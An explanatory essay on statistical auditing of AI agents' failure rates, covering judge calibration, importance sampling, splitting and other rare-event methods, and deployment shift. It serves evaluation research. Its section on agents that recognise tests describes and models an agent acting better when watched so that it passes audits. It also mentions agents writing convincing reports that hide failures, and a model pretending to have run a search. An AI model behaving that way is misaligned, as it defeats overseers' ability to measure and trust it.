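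Basic prediction-powered inference makes no correction based on the calibration set, so its estimate for the new answers is 40%. Rogan–Gladen gives (40% − 10%)/0.6 = 50%, which is the true rate. Rogan–Gladen is the right choice if only the share of failures has changed.

Fiedler objects that a judge's error rates can depend on whose answers it grades. He tested this with answers from two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. Both judges told right answers from wrong ones far better when Qwen had written them. Their J values were 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's answers, and 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's.

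| Method (biology questions) | Gemma's estimated lead, Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With shared calibration, the correction made the raw scores' error much larger, and the 95% intervals showed a clear lead for the wrong model. Separate calibration for each model avoided that false clear lead, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals were then more than 90 points wide. PPI++ did put the right model ahead, but its estimate of the lead was too large. Its intervals excluded the true difference for one judge and barely included it for the other.

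Fiedler recommends comparing the judge's J on the two models before sharing a calibration set, but finding no clear difference doesn't show that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges, and the models were almost equally accurate. Sharing a calibration set still made Gemma look less accurate by 5.7 or 8.9 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

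The same thing could easily happen with two versions of an agent. Suppose both fail 20% of the time, but the new version writes more convincing reports of its work. The judge catches 90% of the old version's failures and only 70% of the new version's, with 95% specificity for both. It marks 18% of the new version's runs as failures, and correcting that figure with the judge's error rates on the old version gives 15.3%. The team would announce that the failure rate had fallen by almost a quarter, although the new version fails just as often and the judge only misses more of its failures.

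Fiedler and Lee et al. therefore describe different changes. Rogan–Gladen still works if the agent's failure rate changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference requires no assumption about those error rates, but it needs human labels from the runs the auditor wants to measure. Fiedler shows that PPI++ becomes Rogan–Gladen when it is used with another model's calibration set and λ is chosen to remove the bias.

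For an audit, changes in the judge's error rates seem the more serious worry, because a new version is supposed to behave differently. Labelling a fresh random sample from each version deals with both kinds of change, and takes little more labelling than checking whether the old calibration still holds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 70%, the team would need about 62 human-labelled failures from each version. At a 20% failure rate, finding that many would mean labelling about 310 random runs of the new version. With the same 310 labels and a large pool of judge labels, PPI++ would estimate the new failure rate to within about 3.3 percentage points.

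## Failures too rare to count directly

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in one run out of 10,000. An auditor who reads 1,000 random runs has about a 90% chance of never seeing this failure. A model judge hardly helps, because nearly all its flags would be false alarms. Many researchers argue that when failures are rarer than roughly one in 1,000 runs, nobody can label enough random runs, so the sampling has to change. The auditor should collect runs in a way that makes failures common, then calculate how rare they are in normal use.

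### What direct counting costs

How precisely you can estimate a low failure rate depends on how many failures the sample contains. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the rate takes about 100 failures, which requires about 100/p runs if the rate is p.

| True failure rate | Runs needed for a 10% relative standard error | Reading time at 20 minutes a run | Clean runs needed to show the rate is below this |
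|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 17 working years | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 167 working years | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 1,667 working years | about 300,000 |

Direct counting is impractical even for a much rougher estimate. A standard error of half the failure rate requires only four expected failures, but if one run in 10,000 fails, that takes 40,000 runs and more than 13,000 hours of reading.

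With an automatic detector, people don't have to read most of the outputs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites OpenAI's evaluation of its o1 model, in which a monitor checked answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts for deception and flagged 0.17%. Generating the outputs still costs money, though, and a full agent run costs far more than one answer.

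Testing each task only a few times can also miss tasks that sometimes fail. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave a small language model 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, with five tries at each. On 4,923 prompts it never failed. When they ran every prompt another 150 times, 790 of those 4,923 produced at least one failure. The overall failure rate barely moved, from 7.50% to 7.54%, so five tries per prompt had measured it well, but they had missed about half the prompts that could fail.

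They then trained a classifier on the first round of results and used it to rank the apparently safe prompts by risk. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of the hidden failures, compared with the 10% expected from random choice. The ranking helps a developer find failures, but estimating how often they happen takes a further step.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from a source in which failures are common, and then gives each run a weight to undo the distortion. If the real agent produces run x with probability p(x) and the altered source produces it with probability q(x), the weight is p(x)/q(x). After labelling k runs from the altered source, the auditor calculates

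estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass.

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in one run out of 10,000, and an altered version does so in one run out of five. If the change makes every failing run 2,000 times as likely, each failure gets a weight of 1/2,000 in the estimate. An auditor labels 100 runs of the altered version and finds 20 failures, so the estimated failure rate for the original agent is (20 × 1/2,000)/100, or 0.01%, which matches the true rate. The standard error is 20% of that rate. Direct counting would require labeling about 250,000 runs to reach the same precision.

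The method is unbiased as long as the altered source can produce every failure that the real agent can. A run that the altered source produces 2,000 times as often as the real agent does counts for 1/2,000 as much, so the two effects cancel on average.

The estimate becomes unreliable when the altered source raises the rate of some failures much more than others. Suppose an agent can delete the wrong file in two ways, each of which happens in one run out of 20,000. In the altered source, the first happens in 20% of runs, but the second happens in only one run out of 10,000. The weights are then 1/4,000 for the first kind of failure and 1/2 for the second.

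In about 99 of every 100 audits, a sample of 100 runs will contain no failure of the second kind, and the estimate will be around 0.005%, half the true rate. In the remaining audit, the sample will contain one such failure, whose weight of 1/2 adds half a percentage point, and the estimate will be about 50 times too high. The average over all 100 audits is right, but the auditor does only one. They couldn't tell from the usual sample that the estimate is too low, because it contains about 20 failures, all with the same weight.

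Long outputs make extreme weights more likely. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the weight of an output is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each ratio is only 1% above 1, the product after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a central difficulty in applying importance sampling to language models.

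One precaution is to draw part of the sample from the original source. If this part is 10% of the sample, no weight can exceed 10. That prevents the largest errors, but a single failure with a weight of 10 in a sample of 1,000 would still add one percentage point to the estimate, which is 100 times the true rate in this example.

### Sampling from an altered model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often five small safety-trained models give harmful answers. It first showed that checking only one answer per request can miss harmful ones. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

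For each request, they then estimated the chance of a harmful answer by sampling from an altered version of the same model and weighting the answers to correct for the alteration. To keep these weights from becoming extreme, the method can return to the original model partway through an answer or mix the two models' predictions. Estimates from 1,000 weighted answers mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000, and the overall saving was 10- to 20-fold.

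The paper's main example is a failure rate of around one in 10,000, estimated from 500 samples. The direct counts are weak evidence for individual estimates that low, because a failure with that rate has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 answers. Angell and colleagues also found that innocently rewording a request could change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise rate for one wording is a poor guide to how a model will behave in use.

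Yang and colleagues estimate the rates of much rarer failures. Their method trains an altered copy of the model in many small steps, and holds the copy closer to the original if a few outputs start to dominate the weights. The training needs no examples of the failure, but it needs a score that rises smoothly as an output gets closer to failing.

They tested it on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. The method used over 800 times less computation on average than direct sampling, even counting the training, for events between one in 10 million and one in a billion that depended on particular tokens appearing. The estimates were still rough. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of repeated estimates using 128 samples from the smaller of their two models fell, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the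 true probability. That is accurate enough to tell one in a billion from one in a million, but not to show whether a fix has halved the failure rate.

### Measuring where failures are common and extending the line

ALE, the method by Reichherzer and colleagues, is for developers who have trained a model to avoid some failure and want to know how rare it has become. By comparing the model before and after the training, it constructs a series of versions in which the failure gets steadily more common. Over part of this series, the logarithm of the failure rate lies close to a straight line. ALE labels a batch of outputs from one version on that part of the line and extends the line back to the real model:

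estimated rate = measured rate × e^(−slope × distance).

The slope comes from the same batch, because the token probabilities of the failing outputs show how quickly each output would become rarer. Scanning the series without labels identifies which version to measure, so all the labels can go to the version where they are most useful.

Extrapolating across several steps is risky because an error in the assumed fall per step compounds. Suppose 12% of outputs fail at a version five steps from the real model. If the rate falls by a factor of five with each step, the real model fails about 38 times in a million. If it falls by a factor of six, the real model fails about 15 times in a million. Any bend in the line between the two versions would add to the error, and the labelled batch can't reveal one.

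Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on versions of one 8-billion-parameter model trained to write secure code. They estimated 41 failure rates from batches of 1,024 labelled outputs and compared them with direct counts, some of which used 100,000 outputs or more. Thirty-seven estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count, and a typical one was off by a factor of about 1.4. Direct sampling with 1,024 labels found no failures on 30 of 49 short coding targets.

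Results were less consistent when the model had to write a whole function, which it could get wrong in several ways. The table shows five of the 12 targets of this kind. A ratio of 1 means the estimate matched the direct count. The last column shows the results of importance sampling on the same labelled batch.

| Direct count per 100,000 outputs | Extended line ÷ direct count | Importance sampling ÷ direct count |
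|---|---|---|
| 390 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 12 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 11 |
| 9 | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.041 |

Importance sampling was far off on three of these targets because the altered versions rarely wrote the programs that made the real model fail. In the row with a ratio of 11, one such program appeared, and its large weight determined the whole estimate. The extended line was usually more robust, but it underestimated the rarest target by a factor of about eight.

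Reichherzer and colleagues could diagnose these misses only because they had the direct counts. An auditor using ALE in place of a direct count wouldn't know whether the labelled batch contained the right kinds of failure. The direct count also found at least five failures for each of the 41 targets, so how well ALE works on failures too rare to count directly is unknown.

### Failures that cluster on a few inputs

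Sometimes the auditor can change only the questions, not the model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied school mathematics problems built from templates, each of which had about 100,000 combinations of names and numbers. The failures were spread very unevenly. On one template, about 82% of one model's failures came from problems containing the fraction 2/7.

Their method starts with random combinations and notes which values appear in the failures. It then draws those values more often, repeats this for ten rounds, and finishes with importance sampling. Computing the weights doesn't require access to the model's token probabilities, because the auditor chose the inputs and knows exactly how likely each one was.

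The savings depended almost entirely on how concentrated the failures were. The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. For the other combinations of model and template, the saving was at most about 17-fold, and sometimes there was none.

Kim and colleagues measured the 156-fold saving by having the model answer each problem 16 times and counting a failure only if the majority vote was wrong. Voting removes random slips and leaves the errors the model makes consistently, which cluster on particular inputs. With four answers instead of 16, the saving on the same template was 1.06-fold. An agent usually handles a request once, so the smaller savings are a better guide to what an auditor could expect.

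Kim and colleagues measured error rates of around one in 10,000 or higher, although their paper's title refers to 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. When they found no failures within their budget, they could report only an upper limit on the error rate.

### Splitting promising runs

Splitting methods break one rare event into a series of more common ones. If a run must get through six stages to fail, and has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each, the probability of failure is 1/10⁶, or one in a million. At each stage the auditor drops the runs that didn't get through and copies those that did, so a few hundred runs per stage may be enough.

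If no run gets through some stage, the estimate is zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) describe zero estimates as a recurring problem for methods that search for rare inputs. Their own splitting method reduces the problem by working on the model's internal activations. They tested it on models with one to four layers, estimating how often one chosen token would be the most likely output.

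Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, split outputs while the model is still writing them. Suppose 1,000 half-written outputs each have a weight of 1/1,000, and ten of them, with 1% of the total weight, look as if they might turn toxic. The method replaces those ten with 500 copies that share the 1%, so each has a weight of 1/50,000, and cuts the other 990 to 500 that share the remaining 99%. The model then continues all 1,000. If only five outputs fail, all of them risky copies, the estimated failure rate is 5/50,000, or one in 10,000.

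The total weight never changes and the original model writes every output, so the estimate is unbiased however the method groups the outputs. But the grouping affects how much the estimate varies. Liu and colleagues tested this on stories written by a tiny language model, in which a toxic ending occurs about 12 times in a million. The method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling with the best grouping, but less than a fifth as efficient with random grouping, where 91% of attempts gave an estimate of zero.

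The best grouping did well on average, with a mean estimate of 12.9 in a million over 40 repetitions, but the standard deviation between repetitions was 20 in a million, larger than the rate itself. An auditor who runs the method once, with about 14,000 outputs, could easily get an estimate several times too high or close to zero.

Splitting does have an advantage when the definition of failure changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling and reused the old outputs. Two importance-sampling methods, one of them Angell and colleagues', gave estimates about 60% too low at the lowest threshold because their sampling had concentrated on the original kind of failure. The splitting estimates with informative grouping stayed within about 2%.

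### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

All these methods estimate how often a specified failure happens. A company may instead want to know whether any of its next 100,000 requests will trigger that failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from a much smaller test.

For each test request, Jones and colleagues measure the probability that the model responds in the unwanted way, even if it never does so in the test. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and the largest account for much of the risk. The researchers found that the largest probability, p, grows predictably with the number of requests, with −ln p shrinking by roughly the same factor each time that number rises tenfold.

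Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If p is the riskiest request's chance of causing a failure, then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the chance is about one in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have found no failures, but by this forecast a much larger number of requests could well produce one.

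In practice, the method fits the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test. With 900 requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% of forecasts of the largest risk among 90,000 requests were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. Errors could be very large, averaging 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), and 34% of the forecasts were too low.

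Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. The test and "deployment" requests also came from the same generator, so the experiments tested how well the method extends to more requests, but not to different kinds of requests.

### Where people still have to label

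These methods still need human judgement, because each starts with a definition of failure. In ALE's tests, the target with eight failures in 100,000 outputs came from a benchmark that checks whether code handles a malicious file safely. All eight programs loaded the file with a safe function but didn't catch the resulting error, so they failed the test without showing the security hole it was meant to detect. A person would have to decide whether they count as failures, and if they don't, the direct count drops to zero.

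People also have to check the automatic detector. One of the Broadwaters scored 200 answers without seeing the detector's results, and those results matched the human scores for 80% of the answers. The reported figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged 17 of 104 acceptable answers.

False alarms are especially damaging in importance sampling. In the wrong-file example, a real failure has a weight of 1/2,000, but a good run has an average weight of about 1.25, because the altered version produces good runs slightly less often than the real agent. Wrongly flagging one good run in a sample of 100 adds about 1.25 percentage points to the estimate, or 125 times the true rate. Missing one of the 20 real failures would lower the estimate by only 5% of its value.

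The auditor should therefore have people read every flagged run in the enriched sample. With about 20 flagged runs, that takes seven hours. Reading the other 80 would take another 27 hours and catch failures that the detector missed. With a sample enriched in this way, a hundred human labels can help estimate a failure rate of one in 10,000, provided the weights are reliable.

### From short outputs to long agent runs

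The experiments described here used short outputs, such as answers to a request, maths solutions, stories and pieces of code. ALE's coding tests capped the output at 48 tokens for short expressions and 160 for the function used as the main example. Yang and colleagues cite agents that delete databases or make irreversible payments as motivation, but they tested their method on text from GPT-2 and a small Gemma model. It is an open question how well any of these methods estimates rare failures in long runs with tools.

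The length of agent runs is the biggest obstacle for methods that alter the model. Every token the agent writes affects a run's weight, and a run with dozens of steps can contain many thousands of them. Tool responses don't affect the weight, because the same call in the same situation gets the same response whichever version of the model made it. Auditors outside the company often can't see the token probabilities needed to compute the weight.

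Splitting avoids multiplying weights in this way. But the auditor has to copy half-finished runs along with the agent's surroundings, including its files, databases and open web pages, which is feasible in a simulated environment but usually impossible on a live website. The auditor also needs an early sign that a run is heading for failure, and Liu and colleagues' results show how much worse splitting works when that sign is poor.

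Changing the inputs looks easier to apply to agents. A company can describe its requests by type, amount, country and so on, then oversample the combinations that fail most, without looking inside the model. How many labels this saves depends on whether agents' rare failures cluster as neatly as mistakes on maths templates do. Failures caused by an unlucky choice late in a long run may not cluster that way.

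### An estimate or an upper limit

A sceptical auditor could reply that an upper limit is better than an estimate nobody can check. If 1,024 random runs contain no failures, the zero-failure rule puts the rate below 0.29% at 95% confidence. This limit requires independent runs and correct labels, but no assumptions about straight-line trends or which failures an altered model will produce.

The rarest ALE target supports this objection. The true rate was about eight in 100,000, but ALE estimated about one in 100,000. A company with a million runs a month would have expected about ten failures and had about 80. If it had used the upper limit, it would have prepared for as many as 2,900, which is further from the truth but safer than an underestimate.

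The usual checks wouldn't have revealed the mistake. Reichherzer and colleagues also applied two versions of importance sampling to this target, and all three estimates were within a factor of three of one another, yet eight to 24 times too low. Trying ALE first on a similar model wouldn't have helped either, because its estimate for the version saved one step earlier in the same training run was within 14% of the direct count.

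But if neither the old version of an agent nor the new one fails in 1,024 runs, both get the same upper limit, which doesn't show whether the latest fix worked. A rough estimate may show a hundredfold improvement, and can help a team decide which of several rare failures to work on first. Enriched sampling also produces failures for people to read.

The choice of figure should depend on the consequences of being wrong. Parulekar and Liu found that the ranking of methods changed with how heavily they penalised underestimates, and suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks may prefer methods that tend to overestimate. When deciding whether to release an agent, the auditor should rely on the upper limit and report any extrapolated rate separately, with its assumptions. If an upper limit of 0.29% is too high to release the agent, an unverified estimate of one in 100,000 doesn't justify releasing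 it.

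## Whether the sampled runs stand for future runs

An auditor can use a random sample to draw conclusions about the population it came from. Before release, that population consists of test runs or runs by an earlier version, but the company wants to know about requests that users haven't made yet. Some researchers therefore hold that no sample taken before release can by itself support a claim about deployment, however many runs people label. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make an early version of this argument about safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

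### What changes between testing and use

Users may bring a different mix of tasks. Take again the agent that fails 2 of 90 address changes and 5 of 10 refunds, for a failure rate of 7%. If refunds grow from 10% to 30% of requests after release, and the agent handles each kind exactly as well as before, its failure rate becomes

0.7 × 2/90 + 0.3 × 5/10 = 16.6%.

An auditor who knows the new mix can make this correction without new labels, but the standard error rises from 2.6 to 4.9 percentage points because most of the estimate now depends on ten refund runs.

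Reweighting can't account for kinds of request that the test never included. Littlewood and Strigini suggest the cautious approach of treating the system as failing whenever an assumption behind the test doesn't hold. Suppose a test shows that an agent fails less than 1% of familiar requests, and 5% of future requests are of a new kind. The failure rate could be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Labelling additional familiar requests would hardly lower that limit.

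The agent may change too. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often several of OpenAI's models misbehaved in ChatGPT. Hateful content appeared in 38.0 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.1, 17.8 by GPT-5.2 and 39.0 by GPT-5.4, so the rate changed by a factor of about two from each of these versions to the next. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied even more within one model's deployment than between successive deployments, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of the drift within a deployment.

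A bug fix can make an agent worse. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs reach a point where a fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. They add that nobody can put an upper limit on the damage a bad fix might do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure.

Runs picked because they looked suspicious give a particularly poor estimate. OpenAI tests its models on "challenging prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the results with rates in ordinary use.

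| GPT-5.4 | Unsafe answers to challenging prompts | Rate in ordinary use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

The challenging prompts overstate the rate of violent content by a factor of about 1,200 and the rate of sexual content by about 60, so no single correction would fix both. They also make violent content look more common than sexual content, when it is actually less common.

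### Agents that recognise a test

An agent might also behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read finished runs and decide whether each came from a test or real use. The copies classified at least 98.9% of the runs from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Some of the tests were private, so familiarity with published questions can't fully explain the result. The clues were often simple, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called solution.py.

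The researchers had asked those copies to look for tests, so their behaviour doesn't show that the agent noticed anything while working. But the agent's own reasoning mentioned how someone might be checking its work in 62% to 76% of runs in two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, and in 0.12% of real conversations.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. Models may also recognise tests without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined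 six models with publicly available weights and found that all of them distinguished internally between tests and real use.

An audit can greatly underestimate an agent's failure rate if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent fails 0.1% of the runs it identifies as tests and 3% of all others. It recognises 99% of test runs and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests. Its failure rate is then about 0.13% in testing and 2.9% in use. It has a 68% chance of passing all 299 runs of an audit meant to show that it fails less than 1% of the time. An agent that failed 2.9% of runs everywhere would have about a 0.02% chance of passing them all. Labelling more test runs would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.13% rate.

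*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That seems reasonable when the evaluator can't tell how much the recognition matters. Testing before release also can't limit what an agent does if its behaviour changes after approval.

### A low failure rate over many runs

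Even if future runs are exactly like the tested ones, a low failure rate per run can add up to a high risk over many runs. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs will fail about ten times in 10,000.

The auditor doesn't know the true rate, but can average over the rates that remain plausible. With a uniform prior, the posterior density after n clean runs is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. If the failure rate is p, the next T runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. Multiplying the two and integrating over p from 0 to 1 gives

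chance that the next T runs are clean = (n + 1)/(n + T + 1).

This is about one half when T equals n. A sample of 299 clean runs is enough to put the failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence, and the table shows what such a sample implies about the runs that follow.

| Future runs | Chance that all are clean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 97% |
| 33 | 90% |
| 100 | 75% |
| 300 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 3% |

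For a 95% chance that the next T runs are all clean, the auditor first needs to see about 19T clean runs. A company with 10,000 runs a month would need about 190,000 clean runs to be that confident about one month. Reading them at 20 minutes each would take about 32 working years.

Littlewood and Strigini made the same calculation for hours of operation instead of runs. If a program has run for t₀ hours without a failure, and testers had no earlier beliefs about it, the chance that it runs another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). Rules for civil aircraft required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testers would have to observe a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without a failure to have an even chance of another billion without one.

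The requirement wasn't absurd, since Littlewood and Strigini note that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They object that nobody could show that a program met the requirement before it went into operation. One way around this, they suggest, is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable, although it is also hard to work out how reliable it then needs to be. British guidelines for nuclear power, for example, assumed that safety software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, which led designers to add separate safety mechanisms. A company can likewise keep backups, so it doesn't need to prove that its agent almost never deletes the wrong file.

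### Evidence from outside the test

The formula assumes no prior knowledge of the failure rate, but a team usually knows something about its agent before testing it. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that a prior could include such knowledge but doubted that it would be strong enough. In their example, a tester who wants to show an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours, essentially has to believe this already before testing.

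A good record with earlier products adds only limited evidence about a new one. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, a uniform prior on its success rate gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed next time. A team whose last ten agents all met their targets would have a 92% chance of success with the next one, assuming it resembles the old ones.

Later researchers looked for ways to use prior evidence without overstating it. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference as a response to the 1993 argument. An expert may be able to state only something limited, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the method considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the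 one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

A prior can also include a belief about whether the program has any relevant faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use confidence that software is free of faults to predict how long it will run without failing. Suppose a team is 50% sure that a particular failure can't happen, and makes the most pessimistic assumption about how often it happens otherwise. After n clean runs, the chance that the next n are all clean is at least 83%, compared with about 50% under a uniform prior. For the next 10n runs, it is at least 60%, compared with about 9%. The chance that all further runs are clean never falls below 50%, however many there are.

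Hardly anyone could be 50% sure that an agent built on a language model will never misunderstand a request. Being that sure is more plausible for failures that conventional software prevents, such as deleting customer records through a read-only account. The team would still need evidence that the restriction works, and the benefit applies only to that kind of failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after 20 years and found its basic message still valid. They denied having set a universal numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, but the doubt was now whether the test set-up and the method of judging results could be trusted. The same doubt applies when a model judges an agent's runs in a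 simulated office.

### When a failed attempt doesn't erase progress

The calculation for many runs also assumes that each run is independent of the others, but some harmful outcomes take several steps, and an agent may try again after a setback. In the milestone example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, 40 failed test attempts supported a 1% limit on the risk for 169 attempts if every setback erased the agent's progress, but for only ten if the agent kept it. The results came from an earlier test in which Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones.

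If a model had an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone, it would fail all 40 attempts 2.5% of the time, since 0.912⁴⁰ is 0.025. At 97.5% confidence, the results are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every milestone. Equal rates are the worst case for both calculations below.

Suppose first that every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning. The agent then has to pass four milestones in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about six in 100,000. In B attempts, such a streak can start in at most B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most

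(B − 3) × 0.088⁴.

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185.

If the agent keeps its progress instead, it needs only four successes in total, however many failures come between them. The chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in 11, which is why the limit is ten. With these success rates, an agent that kept its progress would almost certainly complete the task within 169 attempts.

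The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. For a million attempts and a risk of at most one in 10,000, evaluators would need about 1,200 test attempts, all failed, if every setback erases all progress. They would need about 16 million such attempts if setbacks erase no progress. The number falls in between if progress is saved at only some milestones. An auditor therefore needs to know whether a deployed agent can keep files, notes or accounts from one attempt to the next. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

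The test doesn't check the assumption that, whatever has happened before, the agent does no better in deployment than from the prepared states. The agent could do better if it learns from its failures, or if its own earlier work leaves it in a better position than the evaluators' preparation did. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite research that found milestone tests can underestimate how often agents complete whole tasks. The calculation is also valid only if the agent can't skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route.

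The assumption can hold on average and still give a wrong estimate. Suppose that in 5% of its campaigns an agent finds a method that always works, and in the rest it never succeeds. In tests of single attempts from fresh starts, it would pass each milestone 5% of the time. If attempts were independent, it would complete a two-milestone task in two attempts 0.25% of the time. Its real chance is 5%, because the method that gets it through the first milestone also gets it through the second.

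### Testing a new version on old conversations

Developers can remove some of the mismatch before release. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, cut each off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The requests are real and rarely look like tests. On each measure, the rate at which the model took a conversation to be a test was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

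Replaying conversations predicted changes fairly well. Across three releases, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases covered by both the replayed conversations and the challenging prompts. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level. The forecasts were closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 of the 20 kinds, and the forecasts were closer for eight of those. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the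 real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering might reduce.

Agents are harder to replay than conversations, because the new version may call a tool in a way that the old one never did. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to online services. A third model, asked to pick the real run from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked that extra information, the third model chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. The test used coding work by OpenAI's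 own employees, so it is weak evidence about agents that book travel or handle refunds.

Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's recent conversations. Forecasts based on a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own data.

### Sampling after release

Once an agent is in use, the company can label a random sample of real runs. The sample reflects the current users, tools and version of the agent, and each run contains few clues to the agent that anyone will check it. But the labels describe only past runs, so the company also has to repeat the estimate after every change and limit the number of runs between checks.

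Suppose an agent handles 2,500 requests a week, or about 10,000 a month. The company expects it to fail about 1% of the time and wants to catch any large increase. It could follow this schedule:

- A new version handles only 500 requests at first. People label 153 of them at random, and the company continues only if no more than three fail.
- The agent then handles all requests. People label 50 random runs a week, and the company pauses the agent if three or more fail.
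- After any change to the model, prompt or tools, the company goes back to the first step and starts a new estimate.

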